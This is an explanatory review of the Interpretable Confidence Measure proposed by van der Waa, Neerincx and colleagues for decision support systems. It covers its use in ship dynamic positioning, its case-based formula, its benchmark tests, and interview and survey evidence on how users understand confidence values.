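# Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems: the proposal of van der Waa, Neerincx and colleagues, and the evidence for it

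## What the authors proposed and why they expected it to help

A decision support system is software that advises a person on a decision but leaves the decision to them. A confidence measure is a number given with each piece of advice that indicates how likely the advice is to be correct. In *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems* (2020), Jasper van der Waa, Tjeerd Schoonderwoerd, Jurriaan van Diggelen and Mark Neerincx proposed the Interpretable Confidence Measure (ICM), which computes this number from similar past cases that the user can inspect. The idea came from a practical problem at sea, where a ship's operator has to decide whether to leave the workstation when the software predicts that the ship will stay in position.

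### The operator's problem

Ships that drill, lay pipe or maintain wind farms often hold their place with dynamic positioning, which controls the thrusters automatically. Sensors measure the ship's position, the wind and the current, and a control system calculates the thrust needed to keep the ship still. As van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) explain in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, the ship can drift off when a sensor gives a false position or the thrusters lack power. The operator has to notice in time, but usually has little to do, and people's vigilance drops quickly during this kind of watch. When something fails, operators first have to work out what state the ship and the automation are in, and close to another platform there may be no time for that. Gutierrez, in *When seconds count*, an article for the Nautical Institute,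 adds that many incidents combine technical faults with operational pressure and human factors.

In 2017 a team at TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, proposed software that predicts whether the ship will need the operator soon, and advises the operator to stay at the workstation or go and do other work. In the version that van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues tested in *ICM* (2018), a neural network forecast whether the ship's drift 15 minutes ahead would be under 5 metres, 5 to 10 metres, or over 10 metres.

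An operator may leave when the forecast is that the ship will hold its position. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that a wrong forecast can then lead to financial loss, property damage and, in some operations, deaths. The 2020 article gives the example of an oil tanker that breaks its connection to a rig and spills oil because the operator did not step in.

The operator in this example over-trusted the system, which means relying on it more than its reliability warrants. An operator who under-trusts the system might ignore a sound forecast and stay at the console through a calm night, needlessly missing time for rest or paperwork. Degrell's (2023) master's thesis, *Autonomous and remotely operated service operation vessels in wind farms*, describes both problems in automation generally. Operators with too little trust may not use a system to its full potential, and operators with too much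 trust monitor it less.

Designers want appropriate reliance, where the user follows advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. The 2020 paper is mostly about trust calibration, which means bringing a user's trust into line with how reliable the system is. The two are closely related, but one can occur without the other, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. Degrell gives an example in her summary of TNO's final report on the ship project. TNO gave operators a tablet and a smartwatch so that they could move around, and the operators were positive about the concept in general, but one captain said he would never let the operator leave the bridge. On his ship, even an operator with perfectly calibrated trust would stay on the bridge.

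### Who did the work

Van Diggelen and van der Waa were both on the 2017 team. In January 2018 they published *ICM*, then short for Intuitive Certainty Measure, with Neerincx and Stephan Raaijmakers. Two months later, van der Waa, van Diggelen and Neerincx (2018) presented *The design and validation of an intuitive confidence measure* at a workshop in Tokyo. It was an interview study with five maritime experts. By then "Certainty" had become "Confidence", and in the 2020 journal article "Intuitive" became "Interpretable". The article also turned the measure into a general framework that allowed different ways of choosing and weighting past cases.

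According to the article's contribution statement, van der Waa was responsible for the concept, method and software. He and Schoonderwoerd did the formal analysis and investigation and wrote the original draft. Neerincx and van Diggelen supervised the work, acquired funding, and reviewed and edited the text. TNO's *Mark Neerincx* page lists him as Principal Scientist at TNO and professor at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), where he holds the chair in human-centered computing. Van der Waa also worked at both institutions, and he later wrote a doctoral thesis at Delft, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for human-AI collaboration* (2022), on the explanations that AI systems can give the people who work with them. TNO funded the ICM research through its own research programmes, and the people who designed the measure also ran its first tests.

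### Four requirements

In the January 2018 paper, van der Waa and colleagues asked for a confidence measure that was intuitive, worked with any machine learning model, and was accurate for a single new case. "Intuitive" meant both that a non-expert could easily understand the measure and that it behaved predictably. The 2020 article separates these ideas and lists four properties: a confidence measure should be accurate, predictable, transparent and explainable.

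An accurate measure gives high confidence that advice is correct when it is, and that it is incorrect when it isn't. The ICM scale runs from −1 (the advice will prove incorrect) to +1 (it will prove correct). The authors' accuracy score counts a success when the value is zero or above for correct advice or below zero for incorrect advice. This is a weaker requirement than statistical calibration, which means that advice with 70% confidence is right about 70% of the time. A measure could get a perfect accuracy score even if advice rated 0.9 were no more likely to be correct than advice rated 0.1.

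A predictable confidence measure rises with evidence for the advice and falls with evidence against it, without sudden jumps. So if the weather starts to resemble conditions in which earlier forecasts failed, the operator should be able to guess that confidence will fall.

The authors distinguish transparency from explainability. A measure is transparent if users can understand the general procedure fairly easily, and explainable if the system can give reasons for a particular value. For the ship, an explanation might be that the system found twenty similar past situations, and that the ship held its position in seventeen and drifted in three. A user could follow this explanation without knowing how the system decides which situations are similar. Knowing the formula also would not necessarily tell the user why today's value is low.

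The authors expected case-based reasoning, which means judging a new case by looking up similar past cases with known outcomes, to deliver all four properties. They admit a tension between two of the requirements. The measure of similarity can be as simple as the straight-line distance between two sets of sensor readings or as complex as a trained neural network. A complex measure may find better matches, especially in data such as images, but the user can no longer see why the system chose those cases.

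### What the existing measures lacked

Machine learning already had plenty of confidence measures in 2020. Van der Waa and colleagues sorted them into five kinds and marked each kind against the four properties:

| Kind of measure | Example | Accurate | Predictable | Transparent | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion metrics | F1-score | no | yes | yes | no |
| Prediction scores | Softmax score | yes | no | no | no |
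| Rescaling | Platt scaling | yes | yes | no | no |
| Probability | Relevance vector machine | yes | no | no | yes |
| Voting | Random forest | yes | no | no | yes |

Confusion metrics summarise how often a model was right and wrong over a set of known cases. They are easy to follow, but the authors mark them as inaccurate because they are the same for every piece of advice. TNO's drift network reached 96.59% accuracy on simulated data, but an operator can't use that figure to determine whether tonight's forecast is one of the other 3.41%.

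The softmax score is the probability-like number that a neural network gives to each possible answer. Van der Waa and colleagues object that users cannot see how it is produced, and that a small change in the input can raise or lower it erratically. In their 2018 workshop paper, they objected that softmax scores can be inaccurate, because a network can learn to be very confident in a wrong output. In the 2020 table, however, they rate these scores as accurate, so their remaining objections concern predictability, transparency and explainability.

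Platt scaling fits a curve that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. According to the authors, this fixes predictability, but researchers developed such methods to prepare scores for further processing and did not intend them to be transparent or explainable.

The probability group contains models that produce a probability distribution over their possible answers. Van der Waa and colleagues mark these as neither predictable nor transparent because, they argue, people find conditional probabilities hard to understand. They do mark them as explainable, which seems generous, since the article's text mentions only efforts to explain the values for specific model types.

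In a random forest, many decision trees each vote for an answer, and the share of votes serves as the confidence. A system can explain this value with examples. Transparency depends on the model, however, and the value moves in steps when the input changes smoothly, so people have trouble predicting it. (The simplest version of the ICM, which just counts similar cases for and against, also moves in steps.)

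These marks are the authors' own judgements. They support them with citations, but they did not show all five kinds of measure to users and test which ones people could predict or understand. Their explanation for the gaps is still plausible: machine learning developers made these measures to check how well a model performs, and a developer can accept a number that an operator on a ship's bridge could not interpret.

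### From the number to the decision

The argument is that a measure with these four properties leads to appropriate reliance because the number tracks whether the advice is correct, and the user understands where the number comes from and can foresee how it will change. The user then follows good advice and rejects bad advice. Some steps in this argument have much better support than others.

Tests on data can settle whether the confidence value tracks correctness, and van der Waa and colleagues ran such tests. For the general claim that case-based reasoning is accurate enough on realistic data, they cite a 2016 review by McLean. This is an odd choice because, judging by its title and the journal, which covers medical education, the review is about case-based learning as a way of teaching students. Support for the claim therefore has to come mostly from the authors' own tests.

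The claim that users will understand the number is better supported. The authors cite research on intuition and expertise to argue that people themselves reason from remembered cases, and a 2014 position paper by Freitas to argue that this makes algorithms that reason the same way easier to interpret. They also cite a 1997 experiment by Landsbergen and colleagues on how a user's own confidence interacts with the system's. As they describe it, a confident user becomes less confident when the system shows a low number. They cite two older works on expert systems to support the idea that explaining the number reduces this problem. They later checked understanding directly by interviewing operators.

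Van der Waa and colleagues cite Walley (1996) on how people adjust their confidence as they gain or lose evidence, to support the idea that users can foresee changes in the confidence value. They state that users expect a system's confidence measure to behave the same way. That may well be true, but they give no citation for it.

The last step, from understanding to behaviour, is mostly an assumption. The article cites several works for the idea that explanations help people use a system adequately and calibrate their trust, but it presents this as a hypothesis about explanations in general. For the claim that a confidence measure can have the same effect, it cites a 2001 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues which, judging by its title, compares methods for estimating confidence in neural networks. In January 2018, van der Waa and colleagues planned a usability study to test whether the ICM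 helps people maintain an appropriate level of trust. The workshop study that followed examined understanding and preference, and the 2020 article leaves effects on task performance to future experiments.

A confidence value may not automatically lead operators to behave appropriately, partly because the right choice also depends on costs. Suppose that an unnecessary watch at the console costs 1 unit and an unattended drift costs 500. If *p* is the probability that the ship will hold, leaving has an expected cost of 500 × (1 − *p*), which is below 1 only when *p* is above 99.8%. An operator who sees 95% should stay, even though the advice to leave will probably turn out to be right. Someone who scored reliance only by whether people follow correct advice would count this sensible operator as under-trusting. The operator also needs high confidence values to match how often the advice is right,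 and the authors' accuracy score does not check for that.

Extra information can also add to an operator's workload. Van der Kleij and colleagues gave 22 students a simulated dynamic positioning task, with and without an aid that pointed out changes in the readings. The aid helped participants recover their awareness of the situation after an interruption, but it raised their workload when they had not been interrupted. The aid was not a confidence measure, so the result does not carry over directly, but it is a reason not to assume that operators will do better with more information.

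Van der Waa and colleagues write that a confidence measure "is not a substitute for a user's own judgement process" and that it should be designed to support that process. They based this partly on their survey, in which respondents still wanted to know about current conditions when the confidence was high, perhaps to keep a sense of control. The system should therefore show past cases that count against the advice as well as cases that support it, because people tend to overlook evidence that conflicts with what they already believe.

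This position is sensible, but it is demanding for the operator in the original example. Operators need fairly up-to-date knowledge of the ship, the weather and the automation to weigh the number against their own judgement, and an operator who has been away from the workstation may no longer have it. The support system would have to help them regain that knowledge as well as supply the number.

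## How confidence is computed from past cases, and how it did on data

The ICM needs a memory of past cases with known correct answers. On the ship, each case is a set of sensor readings, and the correct answer is known 15 minutes later, when the ship has either drifted or stayed put. Van der Waa and colleagues treat the system that gives the advice as a black box, so their method works for a neural network, a random forest or anything else that picks one answer from a list. They calculate confidence from the memory in four steps.

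### From memory to number

The first step is to update the memory, which has a fixed size. In the 2020 examples it is a queue, where each new case pushes out the oldest. This could work badly at sea, because a long calm spell would push out every storm case. In the January 2018 version, van der Waa and colleagues made a new case more likely to enter the memory if some time had passed since the last addition, if it was unlike the cases already there, or if few stored cases had the same correct answer. That keeps rare events in the memory, but it can also make them look more common than they are. For example, drifting might fill a third of the memory even though the ship drifts in only one case out of a hundred.

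The system then selects the stored cases that are most relevant to the present one. In the authors' examples these are the *k* nearest neighbours, meaning the *k* cases at the shortest distance from the present readings. Next, it separates them into cases where the present advice would have been correct and cases where a different answer was correct. Finally, it gives each case a weight and computes:

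confidence = (weight for − weight against) ÷ (weight for + weight against)

The result is +1 if every selected case supports the advice, −1 if none does, and 0 if the weights for and against are equal. The 2018 papers used only the share of the weight in favour, which runs from 0 to 1. The two scales carry the same information, but the newer one is easier to misread because a confidence of 0.6 means 80% of the weight supports the advice, not 60%.

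### Counting cases and weighting them

Van der Waa, Neerincx and colleagues give three examples of the measure. ICM-1 gives every neighbour the same weight, so confidence depends only on how many neighbours support the advice and how many don't. If four of five support it, confidence is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6.

ICM-2 gives closer neighbours more weight. In the 2018 paper, the weight is exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance to the neighbour and σ controls how quickly the weight falls off. ICM-2 sets σ to the distance to the nearest case that was not selected, which is the sixth-nearest case if *k* is five. ICM-3 sets σ to the average distance between the present case and its selected neighbours, so the weight falls off faster where the stored cases lie close together.

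These choices can matter a lot. Suppose that the one contrary neighbour is very close, at distance 0.2, and the four supporting neighbours are all at distance 2. If σ is 1, the contrary case has a weight of 0.98 and the four supporting cases have a combined weight of only 0.54, so confidence is (0.54 − 0.98)/(0.54 + 0.98), or about −0.29. The same five neighbours give quite different values under the other rules:

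| Rule | σ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ICM-1 (counting) | none | 0.60 |
| ICM-2, if the sixth case is at distance 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.49 |
| ICM-3 | 1.64 | 0.31 |
| Fixed σ | 1 | −0.29 |

So if the ship drifted on a night almost identical to tonight, the operator might get either encouragement or a warning, depending on a setting they probably never see. In 2018, van der Waa and colleagues tuned σ by hand for each of their synthetic data sets, to values between 0.25 and 0.75. ICM-2 and ICM-3 set σ automatically, but they still give different weights to a single very similar case.

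Van der Waa and colleagues also provide a sentence template for explaining the result. With ICM-1, the operator in this example would read that the system is 0.6 confident that the ship will hold its position, based on five similar past cases, and that the advice was right in four of them and would have been wrong in one. That explanation is clear, but with a fixed σ of 1 the same template would show a confidence of −0.29 next to a count of four to one in favour, and the operator would have reason to suspect an error.

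Van der Waa, Neerincx and colleagues propose showing users the past cases themselves, for example in a parallel-coordinates plot. Each case is a line crossing several vertical axes, one for each reading, so the user can see which past cases resemble the present one and in what respects. They suggest that users might adjust the settings if the system seems to have selected the wrong evidence. Abeyrathna and Hafver, at the Norwegian company DNV, also want systems to explain their uncertainty, because they think a measure of uncertainty has limited value to people who don't understand its basis.

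### What the formula leaves out

The ICM's formula compares the present advice with the correct answers in past cases. It does not use the advice that the system gave in those cases, so it does not calculate how often the system was right in similar situations. The January 2018 paper nevertheless describes the measure as based on the model's past errors.

Suppose the memory contains twenty similar situations, and the ship held its position in seventeen of them. The network now forecasts that the ship will hold, so ICM-1 gives a confidence of (17 − 3)/20 = 0.7. The confidence would still be 0.7 if the network had wrongly forecast a drift in all seventeen. The template's wording, that the advice was correct in those cases, is a little misleading because the system may not have given that advice in any of them.

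Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues, in *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning*, chose the other design. They find the most similar past cases, run the classifier on each, and report the fraction it gets right. For the network above, this would be at most 3 out of 20. They tried the method on about 1,900 faulty steel plates, using a weak classifier that was right a little over 70% of the time. The classifier gave some plates a high probability even though it did very badly on similar plates.

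Olsson and colleagues' measure reflects how often the system was right in similar past cases, whereas the ICM is more like a second opinion. A user deciding whether to trust this system in this weather would probably want the system's track record. But that record can mislead if the memory contains the cases the system learned from. The random forests in the 2020 tests got 100% of their training cases right, so a track record based on those cases would show no errors anywhere. The ICM avoids this problem because it doesn't count the system's past successes.

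The formula also gives an answer positive confidence only if it has more than half of the total weight. Suppose there are three possible answers and ten equally weighted neighbours, split 4, 3 and 3. The leading answer is the best available advice, but its confidence is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2, which on the measure's scale means that it is more likely to be wrong than right. That is accurate, but a user might take a negative number as a reason to choose one of the other answers, both of which would score −0.4. On the ship, a past drift of 6 metres also counts as much against a forecast of "under 5 metres" as one of 50 metres.

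Because the formula divides by the total weight, only relative distances affect confidence. In a storm unlike anything in the memory, confidence would still be +1 if the nearest cases agreed, even though none of them was near. In their workshop paper, van der Waa and colleagues write that confidence will be unknown or uniform if there are no similar situations, but the formula alone does not produce this result. The 2020 article's separate formula for ICM-2 seems to divide by the number of cases instead, which would move confidence towards zero when all the cases are remote, but that formula doesn't follow from the general definition. A designer could fix the problem by withholding the number when even the closest case is too far away.

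### The 2018 tests

The accuracy score for confidence depends only on its sign, so a rule that gave every piece of advice a confidence of +1 would score the same as the classifier's own accuracy. One classifier in the 2020 tests recognised 98.22% of handwritten digits, so this rule would score 98.22% on it without ever giving a warning.

Another odd property of the score is that, when there are only two possible answers, it doesn't depend on the quality of the advice. Confidence is positive when the neighbours' weighted vote agrees with the advice and negative when the vote goes to the other answer. Apart from ties, the sign is therefore right exactly when the vote is right, so the score measures how well the neighbours would do as a classifier.

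In 2018, van der Waa and colleagues used four synthetic data sets, each with 5,000 training points and 1,000 test points in four clusters belonging to two classes. The sets differed in how much the clusters overlapped and how many wrong-class points they contained. The advice came from a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary between classes, and it was right 99%, 75%, 94.2% and 72.5% of the time on the four sets.

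Van der Waa and colleagues compared the ICM with a second model stacked on top of the SVM. The idea came from Park, Kyriakidis and Hong (2016), who mapped land cover from satellite radar in *Spatial Estimation of Classification Accuracy Using Indicator Kriging*. Their method uses logistic regression to convert the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes into a probability that the classification is correct. A narrow gap suggests that the classifier could easily have chosen the other class.

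The ICM scored higher on accuracy than this rival measure on all four data sets, although both did worse when the clusters contained mixed labels. Van der Waa and colleagues also plotted the two measures and found that the rival changed erratically away from the training data, while the ICM changed more smoothly. They judged this by eye and did not ask users to predict any values.

The test favoured the ICM in some ways. Van der Waa and colleagues chose straight-line distance partly because it could separate the classes in these data. They also seem to have used only part of the rival method. Park and colleagues correct the regression's estimate with kriging, a way of interpolating between locations, so that known successes and errors nearby raise or lower the estimate. The 2018 description omits this step, which is the part of the rival method most similar to the ICM.

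The ship test was more realistic, although the data were still simulated. The researchers modelled a small vessel with four thrusters, using weather records from a single buoy in the North Sea. They simulated two years of operation, trained the drift network on 80% of the data and kept 20% for testing. Across twenty samples of the test data, the ICM again beat the stacked model. Both were close to chance when the memory was very small, but the ICM's performance levelled off at around 20 stored cases, which is few enough to show to an operator, who could realistically look through them.

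The 2020 article reports that ICM-3 was 87% accurate on the ship system and credits the figure to the 2017 project. The drift network itself was right 96.59% of the time. If the 87% refers to the same network and a normal mix of conditions, always trusting the forecast would have scored almost ten percentage points higher than the ICM. Out of 10,000 forecasts, about 341 would be wrong, and the ICM would misjudge whether the forecast was right in 1,300 cases. Even if it flagged all 341 bad forecasts, it would also flag 1,300 good ones, so about four in five of its warnings would be false alarms.

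A ship's captain might accept this, given the consequences of a drift, but would want to know how many of the 341 bad forecasts the ICM caught, which can't be worked out from a single accuracy figure.

### The 2020 tests

In 2020, van der Waa and colleagues first compared their three example measures on a synthetic problem with two classes. The confidence of ICM-1 changed abruptly from place to place with two neighbours and more smoothly with eight. ICM-2 and ICM-3 were smoother still, but with eight neighbours their confidence was generally low. The researchers explain that when *k*, the number of neighbours, is large compared with the memory, the selection includes almost every stored case, and confidence drifts towards the overall balance of the two classes.

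They then tested ICM-3 on two standard data sets, one for diagnosing heart disease (227 patients for training, 76 for testing) and one for recognising handwritten digits (1,347 images for training, 450 for testing). On each, they used an SVM, a random forest and a multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network). They compared ICM-3 with other confidence measures: Platt scaling for the SVM, the share of votes for the random forest and the softmax score for the network. Over ten runs, ICM-3 did about as well as the others.

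This result is weaker than it looks because of how van der Waa and colleagues adapted the score. The other measures run from 0 to 1, and one counted as right about an incorrect classification only if its confidence was zero. That almost never happens, because with ten possible digits the softmax score of the chosen digit is always at least 0.1, and a Platt curve approaches zero without reaching it. The other measures therefore got essentially no credit for low confidence in a wrong answer, even if they gave it 0.15 and gave correct answers 0.99. Their scores must have been close to the accuracy of the classifiers, so a tie with them means that the ICM did roughly as well as always trusting the advice.

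The heart data also make it hard to tell the measures apart. The three classifiers correctly classified 73.68%, 76.32% and 77.63% of the test patients, so the best was right about only three more patients than the worst.

Van der Waa and colleagues did not report a test of statistical calibration for any version of the ICM. They could have done this by grouping the advice by confidence and checking how often each group was correct. Such a test would be especially useful for the ship, where the operator may need to distinguish a 95% chance of holding position from a 99.8% chance. The ICM-1 could not express that difference with ten equally weighted neighbours, because the share in favour can only move in steps of 10 percentage points.

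In other tests from 2020, with *k* fixed at 10, the ICM remained accurate when its memory held only about 10% as many cases as the classifiers needed for training. For the heart data, that is about 23 patients, so the ten "most similar" cases would make up almost half of the memory.

Van der Waa and colleagues also tested what happens when the data change, using a synthetic six-class problem with an abrupt shift after 100 points. ICM-3, with its queue, recovered almost as well as a random forest retrained after every new point. This supports the claim that the measure can adapt without retraining. The test is harder than the benchmarks because a classifier that nobody updates will make many more errors after such a shift. But the queue only helps once correct answers arrive, which takes 15 minutes on the ship, while a hospital might wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

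### Choosing what counts as similar

Better evidence for the case-based approach comes from a similar system for a Dutch bank, described in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019). The system was meant to help analysts decide which alerts to believe. For each alert, it retrieved similar past transactions and calculated the share that were fraudulent, which is the same quantity the ICM computes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Weerts and colleagues then tested whether this share ranked true alerts above false ones, which a rule that trusts every alert cannot do.

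The share of similar cases mostly ranked alerts better than the model's own confidence on three of four data sets, including the bank's real fraud data. On the fourth, which covered people's incomes, it did worse on average. Among the case-based variants, the one that ignored how similar each neighbour was always did worst, which favours ICM-2 and ICM-3 over plain counting. On the fraud data, the method typically needed at least about 20 neighbours to beat the model. These results come from a simulated analyst who follows the formula exactly, so they show that the information is useful but not that people use it well.

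Weerts and colleagues also tested several definitions of similarity. The simplest compares the transactions' features, such as the amount. Another compares SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to the model's output, so two transactions are similar if the model flagged them for similar reasons. SHAP similarity did best on three of the four data sets.

This illustrates the trade-off between accuracy and transparency that van der Waa and colleagues describe. An analyst can check whether two transactions have similar amounts, but would have to trust the system about whether the model treated them alike. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that simplified explanations of a complex similarity measure might help, and that researchers should find out where users will tolerate complexity. Even straight-line distance is not completely transparent, since someone has to decide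 how many degrees of wind direction count the same as one metre of wave height.

Van der Waa and colleagues consider conformal prediction closely related to their method. It also works with any model and often relies on similarity to past cases, but it gives a set of answers rather than one answer with a confidence number. The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The ship's system might list only "under 5 metres" in calm weather and add "5 to 10 metres" in uncertain conditions. The guarantee holds on average over many cases and only if new cases resemble the old ones, so it would not protect an operator from a sudden change in conditions.

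Johansson and Sönströd (2019) argue in *How Sure are You?* that these guarantees make conformal prediction a very good basis for communicating confidence to users. The ICM has no comparable guarantee, and van der Waa, Neerincx and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in future work. For the ship, a combined system could list the drifts it can't rule out and show the operator the past nights on which that list is based.

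## What ship operators and survey respondents said

Van der Waa and colleagues expected people to find the ICM easier to understand than other confidence measures, and therefore to prefer it. They tested this in interviews with maritime professionals and later in an online survey about self-driving cars. The maritime professionals understood the ICM best, but most of them preferred a different measure.

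### Interviews at a simulated workstation

For the 2018 workshop paper, van der Waa and colleagues recruited five maritime experts who might later use the ship software and knew nothing about machine learning. The participants first worked through realistic scenarios at a simulated workstation, where a virtual assistant made predictions and gave a confidence value with each one. The researchers then explained three ways of calculating confidence: the ICM, the network's own softmax score, and the stacked model from the January 2018 tests.

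Participants went through the measures twice during the interview. They first read a short description of each measure, rated their own understanding, asked questions, and explained the measure in their own words. They then did the same with three worked examples of each measure, in text and pictures. The experiment's supervisor rated their understanding from their questions, and a machine learning expert rated it from their explanations. All ratings were on a scale of 1 to 4. At the end, participants chose the measure they preferred and explained a given confidence value, and the expert checked whether that explanation matched one of the three measures.

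Asking people to explain a measure is a much better test than asking whether they understand it, and here the two methods produced different results. All five participants believed they had at least a basic grasp of every measure, but the supervisor and the expert disagreed with them about the softmax score and the stacked model. Both gave the ICM higher ratings on average, and only one participant could not follow its written description. Most participants could name situations in which the ICM would work well or badly.

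Participants had trouble with the softmax score because they found it hard to see how a model could learn something and store it as parameters. They had less difficulty with the ICM, whose values can be traced to past situations. They explained the stacked model least accurately. Nearly all of them thought it combined the ICM with a probability from the network.

Five people are too few to show how most operators would do. The researchers also wrote the descriptions themselves, and the supervisor and the expert could not rate blind, because an explanation reveals which measure it is about. The participants understood the general idea of looking up similar situations, but that idea would not help an operator predict the effect of the weighting setting σ.

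Two of the five saw no use for a confidence value. They thought that predictions should always be correct and that the system should not show them otherwise. No forecast can always be correct, but a weaker version of this rule is sensible. The system could advise leaving the workstation only when confidence is above some threshold, such as the 99.8% in the earlier example, and the operator would otherwise stay. The designers would still need a statistically well-calibrated confidence measure, but the operator would never have to look at it. Van der Waa and colleagues concluded from the mixed opinions that systems need to adapt their explanations to the individual user.

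### Two accounts of the interviews

The 2020 article summarises the interviews and refers readers to earlier work for the details. The only 2018 paper by the team in its reference list is the January one, which contains no interviews. The details are in the workshop paper, and they don't quite match the summary:

| | 2018 workshop paper | 2020 article |
|---|---|---|
| Measures compared with the ICM | Softmax score and stacked model | Softmax score and Platt scaling |
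| Structure of the interview | Two stages | Three phases |
| Measure that participants understood best | ICM | ICM |
| Measure that participants preferred | Stacked model (three of five) | Softmax score (no count given) |

The disagreement about the measures may be partly due to differences in naming. Platt scaling and the stacked model both fit a logistic curve to a classifier's output, and van der Waa and colleagues had used them together in January 2018, when Platt scaling supplied the class probabilities that the stacked model needed. "Platt scaling" could therefore be a loose name for the same thing. But the two would sound different to an operator, because Platt scaling corrects a model's scores, while the stacked model is a second model used to assess the first.

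The disagreement about preferences is harder to explain. People may have changed their minds during the interview. In the 2020 account, operators chose the softmax score in the first phase, after hearing only the descriptions. In the third phase they described their ideal measure, and some wanted a combination of the ICM and the softmax score. Participants in the 2018 account mistakenly thought the stacked model was something very similar, so both accounts may be describing the same wish, but this is a guess. Where the two conflict, the workshop paper is probably more reliable, because the researchers wrote it closer to the event and gave numbers.

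In both accounts, people understood the ICM best but preferred another measure. When the interviewers asked why, participants said that estimating confidence is difficult in their work, so they expected a good measure to be very complex. Some liked the case-based approach but thought it was too simple to be accurate on its own, so they wanted to add the softmax score. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that users may prefer complexity even when they need transparency.

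The participants' worry about accuracy was reasonable, since the ICM's reported accuracy on the ship system was lower than that of the forecasts. But complexity was a poor guide to accuracy, because the ICM scored higher on the simulated ship data than the stacked model that three of the participants preferred.

The finding also complicates the argument for transparency, because operators may understand the ICM perfectly and still ignore it as too crude, or trust the softmax score without understanding it because it sounds sophisticated. According to the 2020 account, however, operators who saw realistic situations with an explanation of a single value from each measure preferred the ICM's explanations on average, because these mentioned past examples and described what each example contributed to the value.

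### The self-driving car survey

Van der Waa and colleagues surveyed 40 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them $0.45 each. The workers read about a car that advises its driver when to turn self-driving mode on or off and gives a confidence value with the advice. They had to imagine that they had owned the car for several years, that it drove well on roads they often used, and that on one of those roads it now advised them to turn self-driving on.

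Respondents first rated, from 1 to 7, how important three factors would be in deciding whether to follow the car's advice. They rated all three highly, but rated past experience with the advice (Z = 3.71, p < 0.001) and predictions about future conditions such as the weather (Z = 2.89, p = 0.004) as more important than understanding the algorithm behind the confidence value. The difference between past experience and predictions was not statistically significant.

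Respondents ranked the algorithm low, which fits a little awkwardly with the ICM framework, since transparency is one of its four requirements. They seemed to care less about the general procedure than about the evidence for a piece of advice, which is closer to what the authors call explainability.

Respondents then ranked five versions of the advice. One had no additional information. The others added a general summary of past experience, the same kind of summary with one specific past case, the present conditions that played a role, or the predicted conditions that might affect the outcome. Of the ten possible pairs, eight differed at the usual 5% level:

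| Respondents preferred | over | Z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| General past experience | No information | 4.39 | < 0.001 |
| Present situation | No information | 3.86 | < 0.001 |
| Future situation | No information | 3.40 | 0.001 |
| General past experience | Specific past case | 3.34 | 0.001 |
| Present situation | Specific past case | 2.77 | 0.006 |
| General past experience | Future situation | 2.35 | 0.019 |
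| Specific past case | No information | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| Present situation | Future situation | 2.00 | 0.045 |

The researchers do not mention correcting for the number of comparisons. With ten tests, the simplest correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, and only the first four rows meet it. Those four still support the conclusions that people want some explanation and that they prefer a general summary of past experience to the version with a specific case. People liked general past experience and the present situation about equally.

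Van der Waa and colleagues take the results as a sign that the ICM matches what people expect from a confidence measure. The match is looser than this suggests, because the survey's explanations described how the car's own advice had turned out in similar situations. The ICM does not calculate that kind of track record, although Olsson and colleagues do. A respondent who wants to know how often the car has been right might therefore not be satisfied with the ICM's number.

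The authors also infer from the interest in present conditions that a system may have to explain how the present situation relates to the past cases it selected, and therefore why those cases count as similar.

### Too much detail, or bad news?

In the survey's specific case, the car's advice had turned out to be wrong. (Elsewhere in the article, the authors describe the case differently, as one in which the driver did not follow the advice.) The general summary did not include such a case. Respondents who ranked the specific case lower may have disliked the extra detail or reading about a failure, and the survey results don't show which. A sixth version of the advice, with a specific case in which the car had been right, would have helped to separate these two explanations.

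In *Cases are King*, a later experiment on a different task, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson analysed ratings from 89 people who used a program that predicted whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The program always explained its prediction by showing the most similar past visitor. In some trials it also compared the two visitors in a table or in text, and in others it also showed the most similar visitor with the opposite result.

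Participants generally rated the explanations favourably, so being shown a specific case did not put them off. Adding the comparison did not significantly change the ratings. But adding the visitor with the opposite result lowered ratings for convincingness and trust by a quarter to a third of a point on a five-point scale, compared with showing the similar visitor alone. This suggests that contrary evidence was also the problem in the car survey, although a visitor with a different result is milder contrary evidence than a mistake by the system. About 90% of the participants had a background in science or technology, so other groups might react differently.

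Lower trust was not necessarily a bad outcome there, because Gates and colleagues had chosen the cases so that about half of the program's predictions were wrong, without telling participants which ones. A participant who Ibecame a little more doubtful after seeing a contrary case was right to do so. Gates and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues, in which contrary cases made little difference overall but were useful when people thought the recommendation was incorrect, which is when an operator would need them most.

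Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that the survey result could reflect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes over information that doesn't. The scenario had told respondents that the car drove well on familiar roads, so a story about a failure went against what they had just read. They argue that systems should show contrary cases anyway, because users need both kinds of evidence to judge how far they can trust the advice.

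The recommendation is sound, but it doesn't depend on the diagnosis of confirmation bias, which the survey did not test. Someone without that bias might also rank the failed case low, because one failure is weaker evidence about years of driving than a summary of many trips. A low rank also doesn't mean that respondents would have ignored the failure on the road. The ICM's sentence template may be a good compromise, since it gives the number of cases for and against the advice in one short summary, and the system can let users open individual cases.

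In their conclusion, van der Waa and colleagues write that participants especially preferred explanations that refer to past experiences and highlight specific ones. The survey supports the preference for past experiences but contradicts the preference for specific ones. Respondents ranked the specific case below both the general summary and the present situation, and its advantage over no information is no longer statistically significant after correction for ten comparisons. The operators in the interviews did like explanations that mentioned past examples, which may be what the authors had in mind.

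### How far opinions go

These opinions are useful to designers because operators who think a measure is too simple to be accurate may never use it, however well it performs. The interviews also revealed misunderstandings, such as the idea of the stacked model, that no test on data would have found.

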